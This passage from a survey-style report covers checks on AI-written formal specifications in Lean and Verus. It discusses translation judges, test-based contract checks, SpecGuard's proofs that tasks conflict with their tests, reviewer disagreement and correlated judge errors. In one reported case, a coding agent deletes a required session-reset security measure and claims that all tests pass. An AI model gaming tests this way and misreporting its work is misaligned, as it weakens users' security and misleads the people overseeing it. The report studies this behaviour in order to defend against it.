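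Dai and colleagues also tested GTED, which converts two statements into trees of operations and measures how much editing would turn one tree into the other. Opus also rated 95% of the pairs that GTED counted as equivalent as equivalent, but GTED counted only 51% of the compiled translations that Opus rated equivalent. In one case, the translation used an arrow for a type that the trusted version expressed with "for all". Lean treats these as the same type, but GTED gave them a similarity of 0.143 out of 1.

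This weakness distorted comparisons between translators. Before the revisions, the Opus and GTED estimates of the share of correct translations differed by at most 7 points. Afterwards they differed by 26, because DeepSeek had restructured statements so they would compile, without changing their meaning. A team using only GTED would have concluded that the revisions achieved nothing.

The trusted version can also be wrong. One exercise is to prove that 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n is never an integer. The trusted Lean statement instead adds up n copies of 1/(n+2), which gives n/(n+2). That statement is also false, because the sum is 0 when n = 0. DeepSeek formalized the exercise correctly, and Opus correctly reported that DeepSeek's version did not match the trusted one, so a correct translation counted as a failure. In a second exercise, the trusted version expressed "p is a zero divisor" as "p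 divides 0", which is true of every polynomial. These were the only two problems where the translation compiled but was judged wrong both on the first attempt and after every revision method.

### Right and wrong answers as tests of a contract

For programs, a rewritten contract can be checked against known answers instead of a trusted contract. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a search task. Given a sorted list and a number k, the program must return the first position where k occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if it does not occur. Each row of the table shows a test of a different faulty contract.

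| Test | Fault in the contract | What the test exposes |
|---|---|---|
| right answer: −1 for k = 24 in [10,20,20,20,30] | requires a position that holds k | rejects the right answer, so it is too strong |
| wrong answer: 3 for k = 20 in the same list | allows any position that holds k | accepts a wrong answer, so it is too weak |
| valid input: the same list | requires each item to be larger than the one before | excludes lists with repeats, so it is too weak |
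| invalid input: [3,2,3] | does not require a sorted list | makes the program handle unsorted lists, so it is too strong |

The direction reverses for inputs, because an extra condition on the input makes a task easier.

Wrong answers are harder to collect than right ones because they need to be plausible. Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from Codeforces, a contest site where participants submit inputs designed to break one another's programs. Each successful attack supplies a valid input and a wrong answer that a real program gave. On average, each of their 581 tasks has 78 right answers and 55 wrong ones, as well as valid and invalid inputs. They extended Verus to turn a contract into a program and run that program on these tests.

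When tested only on right answers and valid inputs, 76.6% of GPT-5.3-Codex's contracts passed. Adding wrong answers and invalid inputs reduced this to 57.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 82.4% to 77.8%. A benchmark that only checks whether contracts accept correct behaviour would have overrated both models, especially GPT-5.3-Codex.

The tests also caught errors that a model judge missed. GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own contracts that had compiled but failed a test, and it approved 49 of them.

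### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

Drift can also make it impossible for any program to satisfy both a task description and its tests. Coding agents often cheat when they get such tasks. In one case, a task asked the agent to keep a security measure that resets a session's identifier, but somebody had altered a test to conflict with the task. The agent deleted the measure and reported that all the tests passed.

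Before any agent starts work, *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tries to prove that a task's description conflicts with its tests. One model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended behaviour. A second model translates the tests into Lean. A third writes a connector that feeds each test's inputs to the function and compares the result with what the test requires. If they differ, Lean certifies that any program agreeing with the function must fail that test.

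One task concerns a date format that should always show the year as four digits. The first model wrote a function that pads the year with zeros, so year 1 becomes "0001". A corrupted test required "001". Lean computed the function's output, compared the two strings and certified the conflict.

Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted one test in each of 349 SWE-bench tasks. For comparison, they gave a judging agent the description, code and tests and took the majority of five verdicts. Both methods used GPT-5.6 Sol.

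| | SpecGuard | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| conflicts detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| conflicts certified in Lean | 51.1% | none |
| conflicting tasks declared sound | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| conflicting tasks left undecided | 34.9% | 0% |
| unaltered tasks wrongly flagged | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard detected slightly fewer conflicts than the judge, but it declared far fewer conflicting tasks sound because it could leave a case undecided, which the judge never did. Also holding back every undecided task would stop about 92% of the conflicting tasks and roughly 24% of the unaltered ones. Other models detected more conflicts, up to 72.8% for Claude Fable 5, but none certified more than GPT-5.6 Sol. SpecGuard cost $0.26 per task, compared with $0.84 for the five verdicts.

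A certificate is only as reliable as the translations it depends on. An expert examined 60 certificates and found 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. One had the right verdict but no valid basis for it. The corrupted test required an error message, but the Lean function had no way to represent an error, so the connector reported a failure without checking what the test required. It would have reported the same failure for any test, so the certificate was vacuous.

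Certificates for unspecified behaviour also need care. In 51 of the tasks, the corrupted test checked behaviour that the description did not specify, and Biyani and Dvijotham consider "undecided" the right outcome there. SpecGuard still certified a conflict in 32% of its runs on these tasks. It may have inferred the behaviour from the code or from general knowledge. That is often reasonable, but a certificate based on such an inference doesn't prove a conflict with the description.

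Writing the Lean function does not seem to be the main difficulty for simple tasks. On a separate set of 187 short problems, Lean proved 180 of SpecGuard's specifications equivalent to human-written ones. In the larger software tasks, 69% of the wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham audited came from the connector.

SpecGuard was also tested on 22 genuine conflicts collected from recent GitHub projects. It detected nine and certified eight of those, left twelve undecided, and declared one sound.

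This approach can't find tests that are too lenient. If the description asks for a sorted list without repeats and no test checks for repeats, a correct program satisfies both the description and the tests, so there is no conflict to prove. Finding that gap requires a wrong solution that passes the tests.

### What human reviewers cost and miss

Mei and Douglas report translating about 1,000 entries of the mathematical library in two person-months, or roughly 20 minutes per entry at 160 hours a month. AI agents did most of the writing, and people made decisions at each stage. Fewer than half of the stated equations had passed their checks by the end of the two person-months.

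Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between model judges and people. Their automatic rule accepts a translation if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro give it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Three reviewers graded 59 translations without seeing the models' grades, and the rule agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 translations (91.5%).

The rule was more reliable when it accepted a translation than when it rejected one. A majority of reviewers agreed with the rule on 44 of the 46 translations it accepted and 10 of the 13 it rejected. In a separate audit of 67 translations that compiled but failed the rule, a majority considered 13 faithful.

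The reviewers often disagreed on difficult cases. Among 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, any two reviewers agreed on 70% to 75%, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.12 to 0.27. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) reports similar disagreement in a software setting. Five reviewers assessed whether reported problems were valid, and they were unanimous on six of the 18 problems that all five decided on.

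One of the disputed translations states that a nonempty set of square matrices, closed under products and inverses, must contain the identity matrix. Textbooks assume that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib gives every matrix an "inverse", using the zero matrix when a matrix is not invertible. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the Lean assumptions but does not contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Gemini gave it 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6.

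A majority of reviewers can also be wrong. In one case, most reviewers accepted a translation that had dropped the assumption a ≤ b, although Lean confirmed that the statement is false without it. A reviewer who can run small experiments in Lean is more likely to notice the missing assumption than one who only reads.

An approved statement can also change its meaning later. In the example from Che and colleagues, someone edits the body of `clamp` so that it gives different results when lo is larger than hi. Every proof still compiles, and the theorems that use `clamp` read the same as when the reviewer approved them. Two of them use `clamp` only through another function and never mention it. ProofPatch records a fingerprint of each approved statement and of every definition it depends on, and sends the statement back for review if a fingerprint changes and Lean cannot confirm that the change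 is harmless.

### Better translators and more false alarms

A judge's rejections become less reliable as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 statements are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of those and 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are right. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects nine of those and 99 faithful ones, so 8% of its rejections are right.

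Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found translation errors in only four. Some of the translations were Opus 5.5's own, so leniency may have lowered that number. But Lean provided some independent evidence by proving the two statements equivalent in nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently.

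### Errors that several models share

Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because models tend to make mistakes on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula for the number of independent votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here, so any number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

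In Kohli's study, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that a panel of ten judges was equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Neither study used formal specifications, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so the exact numbers may not carry over. But Zhang and colleagues' two judges also overlapped heavily. Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so requiring Gemini's approval as well removed only 17.

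The rewriter can also share the judges' errors. If it misreads an ambiguous requirement, a judge with similar training may misread it the same way and miss the error. Asking one model several times, as RePro does, protects against this even less than asking several models. A person can settle such a case by knowing or asking what the author meant, much as Bloom did when choosing between versions of Erdős's questions.

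For other errors, a different kind of check is often more useful than another opinion. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and a back-translation check all accepted the false textbook bound, but substituting eᶻ disproved it.
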